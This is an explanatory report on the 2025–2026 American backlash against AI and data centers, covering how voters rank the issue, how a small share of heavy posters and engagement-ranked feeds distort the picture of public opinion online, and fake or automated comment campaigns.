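# Online attention, voter priorities and the political durability of the AI backlash

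## What it means for the public to care about AI

The AI backlash is public and organised opposition to artificial intelligence products, the companies that make them and the data centers (warehouse-sized buildings full of computers) that run them. People have expressed it in polls, protests, county hearings, votes and laws. In the United States, where most of the evidence comes from, it grew quickly between 2025 and the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. People who followed politics on social media in that period saw arguments about AI almost daily, but most voters did not mention AI when pollsters asked them to name the country's main problem.

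The central question is why AI takes up so much of online politics and so little of most voters' attention, and what this implies about whether opposition to AI will last as a political force. A small, vocal group may have made a minor issue look large, or the online argument may be an early sign of a concern that most voters do not yet rank above the price of food. To tell which is happening, we need to know who writes the posts, what platforms amplify, how polls measure priorities and when concern affects how people vote. Opposition is durable if it still affects votes, party positions or law after a stated period, such as two or four years.

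Forecasts of AI's political importance differ widely. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire predicted that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, while granting that it played no part in the 2024 election. *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argued nearly the opposite, on the grounds that Americans have felt negative about social media for ten years and no meaningful political action has followed. Both accept that Americans dislike AI and rank it low among their priorities. McGuire expects job losses and other disruptions to make AI a personal issue, whereas in the blog's precedent, dislike of social media never became personal enough to matter politically.

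### Opinion, salience and action

A person's opinion is the side they take on an issue, such as opposing a nearby data center. Issue salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues, whichever side they take. Neither determines whether they will vote or organise on it.

Denise, an imagined hospital receptionist in Ohio, dislikes AI. She finds her bank's chatbot useless and suspects that software will one day do her job, and if a pollster asks whether AI worries her, she says yes. But she goes weeks without thinking about it. She thinks about rent and groceries, and in November she votes for the candidate she trusts to bring prices down. Her opinion of AI is negative, but the issue has low salience for her and does not affect her vote. A poll that asked only for opinions would count her with someone who pickets construction sites.

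Salience is relative, so the salience of AI can change even when nothing about AI has changed. People have limited time and attention, as the political scientists who write for Good Authority point out, and when they start to care more about one issue, they may care less about another. Covid-19 became the top concern of voters worldwide once it was spreading fast, but economic worries overtook it again after 2021. A war or a recession could push AI further down Denise's list of concerns, while layoffs at her hospital could move it up.

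Even voters who care about AI may be unable to act on that concern in a general election. They need candidates who differ on the issue, and in 2026 candidates of both parties ran advertisements against data centers, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). In Pennsylvania, the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, moved from general support for data centers to restrictions on them after his Republican opponent attacked him as too friendly to technology firms. The two candidates therefore differed less on the issue by autumn than in spring. Party loyalty is another obstacle. Good Authority also notes that some researchers doubt that survey answers about an issue's importance predict people's votes very well.

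*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) compares people's opinions about AI with their willingness to act on them. It reports a late 2024 survey on AI and automation of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In the control group, which had read no political message beforehand, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they intended to sign one of three Change.org petitions, and about 3% signed when given a link at the end of the survey. Results were similar in the three countries. Three percent is not negligible, since it would come to 6.8 million signatures if scaled up to the American population. But respondents had just completed a survey on the subject and had the link in front of them, and presumably far fewer people would look for a petition unprompted.

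In the same study, the researchers showed some respondents, chosen at random, a fictitious political statement about AI that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The balanced statement raised the share who wanted government intervention by 4 percentage points, but people who read a balanced or an optimistic statement became about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. A message can apparently increase support for government intervention while making people less willing to take political action themselves.

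Denise's mild dislike could still count in two ways. The first is through a ballot measure. If her county asks her whether to allow a data center, AI no longer has to compete with rent and groceries for her vote, so her mild dislike is enough to decide it. This helps explain how opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November 2026, even though a Republican pollster found that 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

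The other route is through prices. If Denise comes to blame data centers for her electricity bill, her vote on the cost of living becomes partly a vote about AI, though a pollster will record it as "cost of living". Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, described something like this to GZERO Media for *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. He expected AI to be "background music" in the year's politics, adding to anxiety about the economy without dominating the campaign.

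### Two ways online discussion can mislead

Someone who judges public opinion by what people post online can misjudge how many people take each side of an issue and how much the issue matters to them compared with others. They can misjudge how much it matters even when they are right about how many people take each side.

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 600 dislike AI and 400 like it, but only 20, or 2%, would name it as the country's main problem. On the town's web forum, half of all posts concern AI, and 60% of those are hostile. Someone reading the forum would correctly judge how the town feels about AI but greatly overestimate how many residents consider it the main problem. If instead only one post in fifty concerned AI, but nearly all of those were hostile, the amount of discussion would match the town's priorities while the tone would overstate its dislike of AI.

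A legislator who misjudges the balance of opinion on AI takes a side that most constituents oppose. One who misjudges voters' priorities may take the popular side and still lose, after campaigning on a subject that few voters were considering. An ordinary opinion poll will correct only the first mistake. It may even encourage the second, because an accurate finding that people worry about AI is easy to mistake for evidence that they will vote on it.

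In the United States, people who read a feed full of complaints about AI are more likely to misjudge how important the issue is to voters than whether voters dislike it. They would be right to infer that more Americans dislike AI than like it, since McGuire cites 46% of voters with negative views and 26% with positive ones. But in January 2026, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in a survey by the Democratic research firm Blue Rose Research (2026), even after rising more than any other issue over the previous year.

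Some of the people with the most at stake in AI policy behaved as if they knew this. Two rival networks, Public First and Leading the Future, spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races in 2026 to influence how Congress treats AI. Curi (2026) reported in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that their advertisements largely avoided the subject. Leading the Future, backed by Silicon Valley investors, also had reason to keep quiet about an unpopular cause, but that explanation fits Public First less well.

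### Issue publics

Average concern about an issue can be low even when a small group of people care strongly about it and may vote or organise on it. Such a group is called an issue public, a term that goes back to *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964).

Members of an issue public are more likely than other people to vote, give money, write to officials and join protests, and some will support whichever party agrees with them on that one subject. This gives them an influence out of proportion to their numbers. For example, a district of 100,000 voters might favour a law by 60% to 40%. If 1% of supporters and 5% of opponents decide their vote on it, a candidate who backs the law gains 600 votes and loses 2,000. In a close race, the candidate does better to side with the minority. Good Authority cites gun control and legal immigration reform as American examples where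 polls show majority support but small, highly motivated groups of voters have kept legislation from passing.

On data centers, unlike gun control, the intense minority and the mild majority lean the same way. Both are inclined to oppose the projects, and resistance to them comes mainly from companies and from officials who want the investment. A few dozen determined residents can therefore put a question before a county board or onto a ballot and expect the mild majority to agree with them. Brookings observes that data centers need local permits and must satisfy environmental rules, which gives opponents legal ways to obstruct them, whereas technology firms largely control how AI products reach the public.

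The size of the issue public for AI is uncertain, and it may not be a single group. In *Issue Publics*, Ryan and Ehlinger (2023) used a new method to identify such groups and concluded that they exist but are smaller and more particular than scholars had assumed. For AI, that suggests separate groups, such as people who live beside a proposed data center, parents worried about chatbots, illustrators, programmers, and people who fear a catastrophe. These groups can unite to stop something. In the essay *Seductive Salience*, Leicht recalls that opponents of a federal ban on state AI laws ranged from artists in Nashville to people convinced that AI will end in disaster. Their disagreements did not matter while they only had to oppose the ban, but began to divide them once the question became what Congress should do instead.

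### AI as an American political issue, 2022 to 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the most prominent complaint in the early political argument about AI was about loss of control. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Two months later, 70% of American voters in one poll agreed with the statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Voters could agree with it without ranking the risk above any other issue.

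Data centers were a niche subject in 2023. A *New York Times* article that year about technology companies looking for land to build them on ran in the real estate section, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Reporting the backlash* (2026). In the 2024 presidential campaign, AI came up mostly as a tool of deception, in faked images of Taylor Swift endorsing Donald Trump and robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice.

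Legislation came before mass concern. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025. Technology companies and White House advisers wanted Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that ban from President Trump's tax bill (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill*, 2025).

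Parents testified to Congress about children's safety in September 2025, after a teenager's death (O'Brien, 2025, *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to 'suicide coach'*). The family of a 16-year-old had sued OpenAI's chief executive, alleging that ChatGPT coached the boy in planning to take his own life.

Anger over household costs, which voters had begun to connect with data centers, helped Democrats win major victories in Virginia and New Jersey in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Abigail Spanberger won the Virginia governorship on a promise to make data centers "pay their fair share" for power. Electricity prices rose 6.9% that year, and GZERO Media attributes roughly 40% of the growth in demand to data centers. The 40% figure does not show how much of the price rise data centers caused, but it made it easy to believe that they were raising bills.

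People feared for their jobs throughout the period, and more so in early 2026, as hiring of young graduates slowed and some companies gave AI as the reason. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser whom Mills quotes, heard this fear from young union members starting their careers in Michigan. He also heard a vaguer version of the complaint about control. He said voters were angry less about any one use of AI than about a world that seemed to be "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. This complaint is very different from the 2023 extinction statement, although both concern who is in charge.

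In March 2026 the White House published a national AI framework that would override state regulation while supporting federal measures on child safety. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called for a halt to data center construction until strong regulation was in place. Between March and August the number of planned and operating data center projects nearly tripled, according to a count cited by Columbia Journalism Review. Unconnected communities faced the same decision at the same time, and residents took encouragement from resistance elsewhere. On 23 May demonstrators at the Utah state capitol protested a proposed data center site of about 40,000 acres.

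By late summer, separate complaints about AI had largely come to focus on data centres. Brookings calls them a "convenient proxy" for worries about jobs, human control and the power of technology billionaires. Leicht expects this to continue, with politicians attaching AI to whatever grievance they already campaign on. He therefore expects AI's importance as an issue to depend more on how Americans feel about the economy than on what AI systems do. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November and that political committees favouring the AI industry struggled to turn their money into victories.

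## How a small share of users writes most of the posts

On most social media platforms, a few people post a lot and everyone else mostly reads. Researchers call this participation inequality. Denise, the hospital receptionist, may scroll past twenty complaints about AI in an evening without writing anything, and other readers can't tell she was there. Someone who judges public opinion by the feed sees only the views of people who post, even before the platform ranks posts by the clicks and replies it expects them to get. The more heavy posters' views differ from everyone else's, the less accurate that judgment is.

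### How unequal posting is

According to the 90-9-1 rule, a rule of thumb from 2006, 90% of users only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% produce most of the content. Kim and Noh (2025) note in *Disproportionate Voices* that nobody has tested the rule rigorously, but measurements on individual platforms show the same general pattern.

The best-known American measurement is a 2019 Pew Research Center study, which surveyed 2,791 adult Twitter users and examined their accounts. A tenth of the users had written 80% of the tweets, according to Search Engine Journal's *10% of Twitter Users are Creating 80% of Tweets*. The figure is now mainly of historical interest, because Twitter has become X and, according to Axios' *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (2025), its American user base has shrunk since 2021.

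Pew Research Center (2024) later repeated the analysis on TikTok. Among American adults on the platform, the most active quarter made 98% of the public videos, and about half had never posted one. Social Media Today pointed out that the posting data came from 869 people who volunteered their account names. These volunteers may not be typical users.

Such percentages depend heavily on who counts as a user. Pew included people who never post, while Kim and Noh counted only people who had commented at least once. They collected 260 million comments that 6.2 million people wrote between 2008 and 2020 under the most-read articles on Naver News, South Korea's largest news platform. The most active tenth of commenters wrote 50% of the comments, and the least active half wrote 15%. The top tenth's share would have been higher if Kim and Noh had included people who read without commenting.

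Activity is also concentrated in work that is more demanding than posting an opinion. On X, volunteers write Community Notes, which correct or add context to other people's posts. Since 2024, the top 1% of note authors have written 36% of the notes rated helpful, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). In *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026) found that inequality of activity stays stable over time within each platform they studied.

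Kim and Noh compared comments on six categories of South Korean news. Commenting was most unequal on political news, while technology and science was among the more equal categories. Inequality also rose during presidential elections and under the most popular articles, and the most frequent commenters were more likely to be hostile. If American discussion follows the same pattern, a small group will write a growing share of the comments about AI as the subject moves from technology news to political news.

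Hostile political posts are slightly more concentrated among a few users than neutral ones. Fulay and Roy (2023), in *Outgroup Animosity Has Risen for Politicians*, studied 67 million tweets and 30 million Reddit comments from 2010 to 2023 that mentioned American parties or politicians. The tenth of users who wrote the most hostile political posts produced 44% of them on Twitter (46% among left-leaning users and 40% among right-leaning ones) and 52% on Reddit. The tenth who wrote the most neutral political posts produced 38% of those on Twitter and 43% on Reddit. Most of the concentration therefore comes from unequal posting in general.

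These figures describe committed partisans, because Fulay and Roy selected Twitter users who followed at least ten politicians. They did not remove automated accounts. When they checked their software against human judgments, only 63% of the posts it had labelled hostile were hostile.

### When unequal posting misleads

Unequal participation does not by itself distort the picture of public opinion. To see what does, let *a* be the number of posts a person writes in a month, and let *x* be 1 if the person opposes AI and 0 if not. Let E[ ] be the average over the whole population, including people who never post, so that E[x] is the share of people who oppose AI.

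To find the share of posts that come from opponents, we weight each person by the number of posts they write, which gives E[ax]/E[a]. The bias is the gap between the two shares:

E[ax]/E[a] − E[x] = (E[ax] − E[a]E[x]) / E[a] = Cov(a, x) / E[a]

The covariance Cov(a, x) is positive when opponents post more than other people, negative when they post less, and zero when both groups post equally often. The formula assumes that people post what they believe.

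In a hypothetical group of 100 people, five oppose AI and post 20 times a month each. The other 95 post once each, and 38 of them (40%) oppose AI. Opponents are therefore 43% of the group but write 138 of the 195 posts, or 71%. The formula gives the same bias of 28 percentage points, which is the covariance (0.54) divided by the average number of posts per person (1.95).

If the five heavy posters were split 40 to 60 like everyone else, they would still write just over half of all posts, but the feed would reflect opinion accurately, because 40% of people and 40% of posts would be opposed. If all five instead supported AI, 38% of people but only 19% of posts would be opposed, so opposition would look half as common as it was.

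Real political groups have biased online discussion toward the left in some cases and the right in others. During the 2008 presidential campaign, Obama's voters were more active online than McCain's. *Partisan Asymmetries in Online Political Activity* (Conover, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2012) found the reverse on Twitter around the 2010 midterm elections. Its sample had 10,741 left-leaning users and 6,747 right-leaning ones, but the right-leaning users produced over 50% more political content. *Ideological differences in engagement in public debate on Twitter* (Gaisbauer, Pournaki and colleagues, 2020) examined arguments about a state election and a riot in Saxony, Germany, in 2019. People who shared posts from far-right parties and politicians were a minority but much more active, and most of their replies went to people outside their group, so those people saw a lot of them.

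The same reasoning applies to issue salience, where the distortion is likely to be larger because heavy posting inflates a rare trait far more, in proportion, than a common one. Suppose 2 people in 100 name AI as the country's top issue and post about politics 20 times a month, while the other 98 post once. The two write 40 of the 138 posts, or 29%. That makes their concern 14 times as prominent online as it is among people, whereas the prominence of opposition in the earlier example did not double.

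Counting only posts about AI almost certainly overstates how much voters care about it, because caring about a subject is a main reason to post about it. Suppose the other 98 people mention AI once every ten months on average. The two enthusiasts then write 80% of the posts about AI. Heavy posters could be for or against AI, but they very probably care about it more than the average voter does. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

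People who don't use a platform count as writing zero posts. In 2025, 26% of American adults used Reddit, up from 18% four years earlier, according to Axios. Almost three quarters of adults therefore had no influence on the opinions about AI posted there.

### Who stays silent

Some people do not post because they have nothing to say. Others keep their opinions to themselves because they expect to be outnumbered. According to the spiral of silence theory, people who think they are in the minority stay quiet for fear of isolation, which makes their view look rarer than it is and leads more of them to stay quiet.

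In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) tested the idea on Reddit. They asked 58 American members of twelve political subreddits (Reddit communities) how likely they would be to post their view on subjects such as abortion or affirmative action. Each of the 439 responses was about one subject in one subreddit. In 72.1% of the cases where participants believed that most members did not share their view, they said they were not likely to post it.

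Even when participants thought the majority agreed with them, they were not likely to post in 52.8% of cases. So silence is normal on Reddit, and feeling outnumbered raises the rate by about 19 percentage points. The question was hypothetical, and the researchers counted anyone who chose the midpoint of the seven-point scale or below as silent.

A 19-point gap between the two sides can still make a community look more one-sided than it is. Suppose 60% of a subreddit's members dislike AI, 40% like it, and everyone knows which side is larger. If 47.2% of the majority and 27.9% of the minority post once each, as those responses suggest, 72% of the posts will be hostile. This bias can arise even when nobody posts more than once, and it favours whichever side members believe is larger. It may help explain why 74.4% of the links on r/politics, a large subreddit for American politics, had a liberal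 slant when 58.6% of its active members called themselves liberal. A few prolific liberal posters could also produce that gap.

Participants were more willing to post minority views in subreddits they saw as diverse, and less willing where moderators removed more posts. People who enjoy image generators presumably keep quiet in a forum for illustrators, as sceptics may in a forum for ChatGPT enthusiasts.

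### Online discussion of AI compared with surveys

The ideal test would link people's survey answers about AI to their posts, as Pew did for Twitter users in 2019. Most available comparisons instead set a collection of posts beside a separate poll. They show that online discussion has sometimes favored AI and sometimes opposed it, depending on the subject, place and date.

Tweets about ChatGPT leaned towards enthusiasm in the first months after its release. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries between 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023. They inferred users' occupations from profiles. People in programming and mathematical work joined the discussion early and were more positive, while people who write for a living joined later and were more sceptical.

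The overall tone became more critical over those two months because sceptics had joined, while the early enthusiasts mostly kept their views. In terms of the formula, *x* stayed roughly the same for each person while *a* rose among the sceptics. Anyone tracking only the average tone would have reported a shift in opinion that had largely not happened.

Enthusiasts also dominate in places that attract users of AI products. *It Listens Better Than My Therapist* (2025) examined social media comments on using chatbots for mental health. Among comments that expressed an attitude, more were positive than negative, and people who had tried a chatbot for emotional support were overwhelmingly favourable. By contrast, in a Pew survey that the paper cites, 79% of American adults said they would not want to use one for that purpose. Prominent people in AI also view it more favourably than the public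 does. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) compared the views of 100 influential figures with those of a sample of Americans and found that the influential figures saw many benefits in AI, while the public saw only a few.

A forum can be unrepresentative even when no small group dominates it. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) covers 137,154 posts by 89,346 users on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum from December 2022 to November 2025, an average of about 1.5 posts per user. That is fairly equal participation, but Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) adds that Reddit's AI communities probably attract technically minded early adopters.

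Most people who speak up about AI and copyright are critics. *Hierarchical Narrative Analysis* (2024) counted 2,721 negative and 277 positive opinions in a collection about generative AI and copyright, but notes that the collection may not reflect society as a whole. Unlike most people, artists and writers have a direct financial interest in the question.

Reddit posts about data centers are only somewhat more negative than poll responses. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) used a language model to classify 798 Reddit posts, most of them from 2025 and January 2026. It found 31% against data centers, 12% in favour and the rest without a stance, or about 2.6 hostile posts for every favourable one. In a YouGov survey of August 2026, 47% of Americans called new data centers bad for the country and 24% called them good, a ratio of about 2 to 1. Critics would only need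 to post about 1.3 times as often as supporters to produce the difference.

The comparison is rough, because the dates differ and some of the posts concerned Canada, Britain and Finland. Also, any post that raised concerns about water, electricity or cost was classified as opposed, and many of the posts labelled favourable were mislabelled or hard to classify.

The responses were much more lopsided than the posts. Hostile posts drew 43,946 comments, 8.5 times as many as favourable ones. Not all of these commenters were hostile, since people also comment to disagree. Users mostly ignored favourable posts and did not vote them down at an unusual rate. The posts that drew the most attention were about a few news stories, such as Senator Sanders's call for a pause in construction and a Wyoming project expected to use five times as much power as the state's residents. Judging opinion by the busiest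 threads would therefore overestimate the opposition far more than counting posts would.

In the United States in 2026, critics of AI outnumbered its supporters. *Dream machine* (2026) nevertheless makes a common argument for dismissing the backlash, that a vocal minority of artists, writers and heavy internet users floods comment sections with anti-AI sentiment while the broader public quietly adopts the technology. It cites a 2024 YouGov poll across 17 markets, in which nearly a third of consumers had become more positive about generative AI over the past year and 22% had become more negative. The poll measured changes in opinion, so it cannot show which side was larger. Adoption does not establish approval either, because people can use a product they distrust.

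### Fake, paid and automated posts

The posts discussed so far came from real people, but online comments can also be faked in bulk. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million fake comments for repeal, many in the names of real people who had not agreed to it. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

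Fake comments increase the number of posts but not the number of people posting, so even a perfect measure of each citizen's posting habits would not correct for them. In this case the two sides had similar numbers of fakes, which partly cancelled out. An official who counted comments would have learned very little about the balance of opinion and greatly overestimated how many people had written in.

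Similar suspicions arose in the AI debate in 2026. In June, OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) described ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI had banned. The people behind them probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They asked ChatGPT in Chinese for short comments and cartoons in English that blamed data centers for rising electricity bills. Apparently fake accounts posted these on X beside links to genuine news reports. The ChatGPT users also asked for code to automate logins across several platforms.

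On 27 August X said it had found a suspected Chinese network of 200,000 automated accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. Walker (2026) noted in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* that X's owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that depend on data centers.

The posts had almost no audience. Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts that had received no engagement (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). X's announcement about the accounts had 3.2 million views. OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in June, so the two companies probably found the same operation.

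Linvill's search could have missed posts without that hashtag, and other campaigns may have gone undetected. Still, these accounts probably had little influence, because each posted two or three times before X suspended it, and most of the measured growth in opposition came later. Walker cites a University of Pennsylvania survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which questioned 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July. In it, 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 percentage points from February and March.

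Posts that real people write with AI tools are harder to detect. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* notes that some of the Reddit posts it analysed may be partly or wholly AI-written, and that there is no reliable way to identify them from its data. These tools make it easier for one sincere person to post 20 times a month, which increases participation inequality without deceiving anyone about who holds the opinion.

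### Frequent posters as early indicators

Heavy posters may show where opinion is going even if they are unrepresentative today. People who follow a subject closely notice problems sooner, and the rest of the public may come to the same view once those problems affect them. Koyama and colleagues take this position and describe their Reddit data as a source of "leading indicators" for policymakers.

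Later events on data centers fit the idea. The gap between hostile and favourable posts on Reddit widened over the 86 weeks that they tracked, up to January 2026. Opposition in the Pennsylvania surveys then rose between winter and summer. In November, voters took the restrictive side on all 42 local data center questions that *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) identified, with a median of 77% support. (Mills's count differs slightly.)

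However, Google searches for "data center" rose at about the same time as the Reddit posts, which suggests that Reddit was reflecting a wider surge of attention as it happened. One success is also weak evidence that Reddit is reliable, because nobody has a comparable list of online uproars that led to nothing. The ballot results confirmed only which side voters would take. Hardly any voters named AI as the reason for their vote, so anyone who had used the Reddit threads to forecast voters' priorities would have been wrong.

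The early discussion of ChatGPT was a poor guide to later public opinion. The people who posted first, in the winter of 2022, were unusually optimistic about AI, but by 2026 more Americans disliked it than liked it. The early posters had noticed the technology sooner and had different interests from the people who came later.

A rise in hostile posts is better evidence of spreading concern when new kinds of people are writing them. In the example of 100 people, suppose the five heavy posters go from 20 posts a month each to 40. The opposed share of posts rises from 71% to 81%, though nobody has changed their mind or started posting. Counting each author once would show no change, since 43 of the 100 would be opposed in both months. If the number of opposed authors rose instead, and the newcomers included nurses and electricians as well as programmers and illustrators, that would be a reason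 to expect the polls to change. But the polls might not change if the newcomers had already held that opinion and had only just begun to post, as was apparently true of the sceptics of early 2023.

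## How feeds make the loudest views look typical

People who read about AI on social media usually see posts that the platform has selected for them. X, Facebook, TikTok and similar platforms use engagement ranking, which means they predict how each user will respond to each post and put the posts likely to get the most response near the top. A small share of users write most posts, so the pool is already unrepresentative, and ranking can make the feed even less representative.

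In their review *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) argue that social media, like a distorting mirror, tends to make what other people think and find acceptable look more extreme than it is. Van Bavel (2026) adds in *Inside the Funhouse Mirror* that political posts are far more extreme than what most people privately believe, so the public looks more divided than it is.

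Feeds can make the loudest views look typical only if platforms favour posts that get reactions, and people react more to strong emotion than to calm argument. Readers must then see an angrier mix of posts than people actually wrote, and take that mix as typical. Researchers have good evidence that engagement ranking makes feeds angrier, but weaker evidence that angrier feeds are why people misjudge each other.

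### How a ranking system scores a post

In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*. They included replying, retweeting, watching a video and staying on the tweet for at least two minutes. A simplified version with three kinds of engagement looks like this:

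score = w₁ × P(reply) + w₂ × P(share) + w₃ × P(like)

Each P is the predicted probability that a particular reader will take that action, and each w is a weight that the platform chooses. Suppose a platform weights replies at 10, shares at 5 and likes at 1, and must rank two posts about a proposed data center. One post asks who will pay for the new power lines, and the other calls everyone who supports the project a traitor to the town.

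| Post (invented numbers) | P(reply) | P(share) | P(like) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.5% | 1% | 8% | 0.18 |
| Angry | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0.38 |

Most readers think almost nobody shares the angry post's view, and many of the replies are from people saying so. The formula counts those objections in the post's favour, so the angry post scores twice as high as the moderate one, although fewer than half as many readers like it.

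The result depends on the weights. If a reply counted the same as a like, the moderate post would rank first, with a score of 0.135 to the angry post's 0.11. With these numbers, the angry post ranks first whenever a reply is worth more than two likes. A platform can therefore make its feeds angrier or calmer by changing the weights, without removing any posts.

Because the predictions are about individual readers, two neighbours can get very different feeds. Denise, the hospital receptionist, never replies to posts, but if she spends two minutes reading one about chatbots replacing receptionists, a system like Twitter's may treat that as interest and show her more posts about AI. A neighbour who scrolls past the same post may see few others about AI. The number of AI posts in Denise's feed partly reflects her own curiosity, but she may take it as a measure of how much everyone else is talking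 about AI.

### Whether anger gets more engagement

Most research suggests that sensational, moralising or toxic posts, and posts hostile to the other party, receive more engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites studies with these findings, including a field experiment that found a causal effect for toxic content.

Disagreement can also draw engagement. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, tested this on Facebook with paid posts for Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation. They first showed posts to about 135,000 users to collect real comments. People in conservative areas commented more often than people in progressive areas but left fewer reactions such as "like", and their comments were overwhelmingly negative. Comment counts alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the posts were more popular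 in conservative areas.

Donati and Song then showed some of the same posts to about a million other users. Each user saw a post with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each. Compared with no comments, opposing comments raised the number of further comments, reactions and shares by roughly 43%, while supportive comments had little effect. The increase was concentrated in conservative areas. It was from a low base, since only about one user in 200 engaged with a post that had no comments, even counting clicks to expand it.

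Hostility may do less to raise engagement once a post is political. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, studied the feeds of X users in the summer of 2024. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but those expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes got no more engagement than moderate political posts. This was a secondary, exploratory analysis. If the result holds more widely, engagement ranking on X may exaggerate how much people care about politics more than it exaggerates how angry they are.

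The people who react to posts may be as unrepresentative as the people who write them. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky in which hardly any participants engaged with toxic or highly emotional political posts. William Brady, the psychologist who led the experiment, concluded that small groups dominate both the posting of extreme content and the engagement with it. A ranking system based on likes and replies then mostly reflects the reactions of those groups.

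### How ranking changes a feed

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with one that had no ranking. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed together in random order. This design separates the algorithm's effect from the effect of users' decisions about whom to follow, which earlier studies often could not do.

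The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the unranked feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical variation among tweets in the unranked feed). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

Milli and colleagues found that participants wanted to see the political tweets the algorithm selected less than those in the unranked feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. This is evidence against the defence that an angry feed simply gives people what they want. But the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and the audit covered only the top of the feed. The platform's name and its owners' priorities have also changed since then.

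Brady's team had more control over the ranking because Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds. The team randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election (Northwestern University, *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content*, 2026). One feed showed the newest posts first, one ranked posts by predicted engagement, and one reduced the influence of very frequent and extreme posters.

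Engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the newest-first feed. For political posts alone, Kellogg Insight reports a 57.3% increase after the election. If a quarter of someone's feed had been political, that increase would raise the share to almost two fifths. They would see much more politics even though the people they followed had not become any more political.

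The feed that limited extreme posters contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-ranked one, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. Brady attributes this to a small number of users having less influence. But according to the university's description, the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear, so limiting frequent posters may not be the only cause.

Ranking adds to the distortion from unequal posting. In the earlier example of 100 people, 43 opposed AI but wrote 71% of the posts. If a ranking system shows each hostile post twice as often as a non-hostile one, 83% of the posts people read will be hostile. Unequal posting adds 28 percentage points to the opponents' share, and ranking adds another 12. Ranking that favored hostile posts more strongly would add more, but the feed would be badly unrepresentative even without ranking.

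### What readers conclude about other people

An unrepresentative feed misleads readers only if they fail to correct for it. They could correct for it by remembering that most people don't post and that angry people post more. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) found that people correct far too little.

In three studies, 1,090 Americans guessed on average that a little over 40% of active Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment over 18 months. The actual figure was 3.1%. They also guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, whereas an earlier study had found that 8.5% did.

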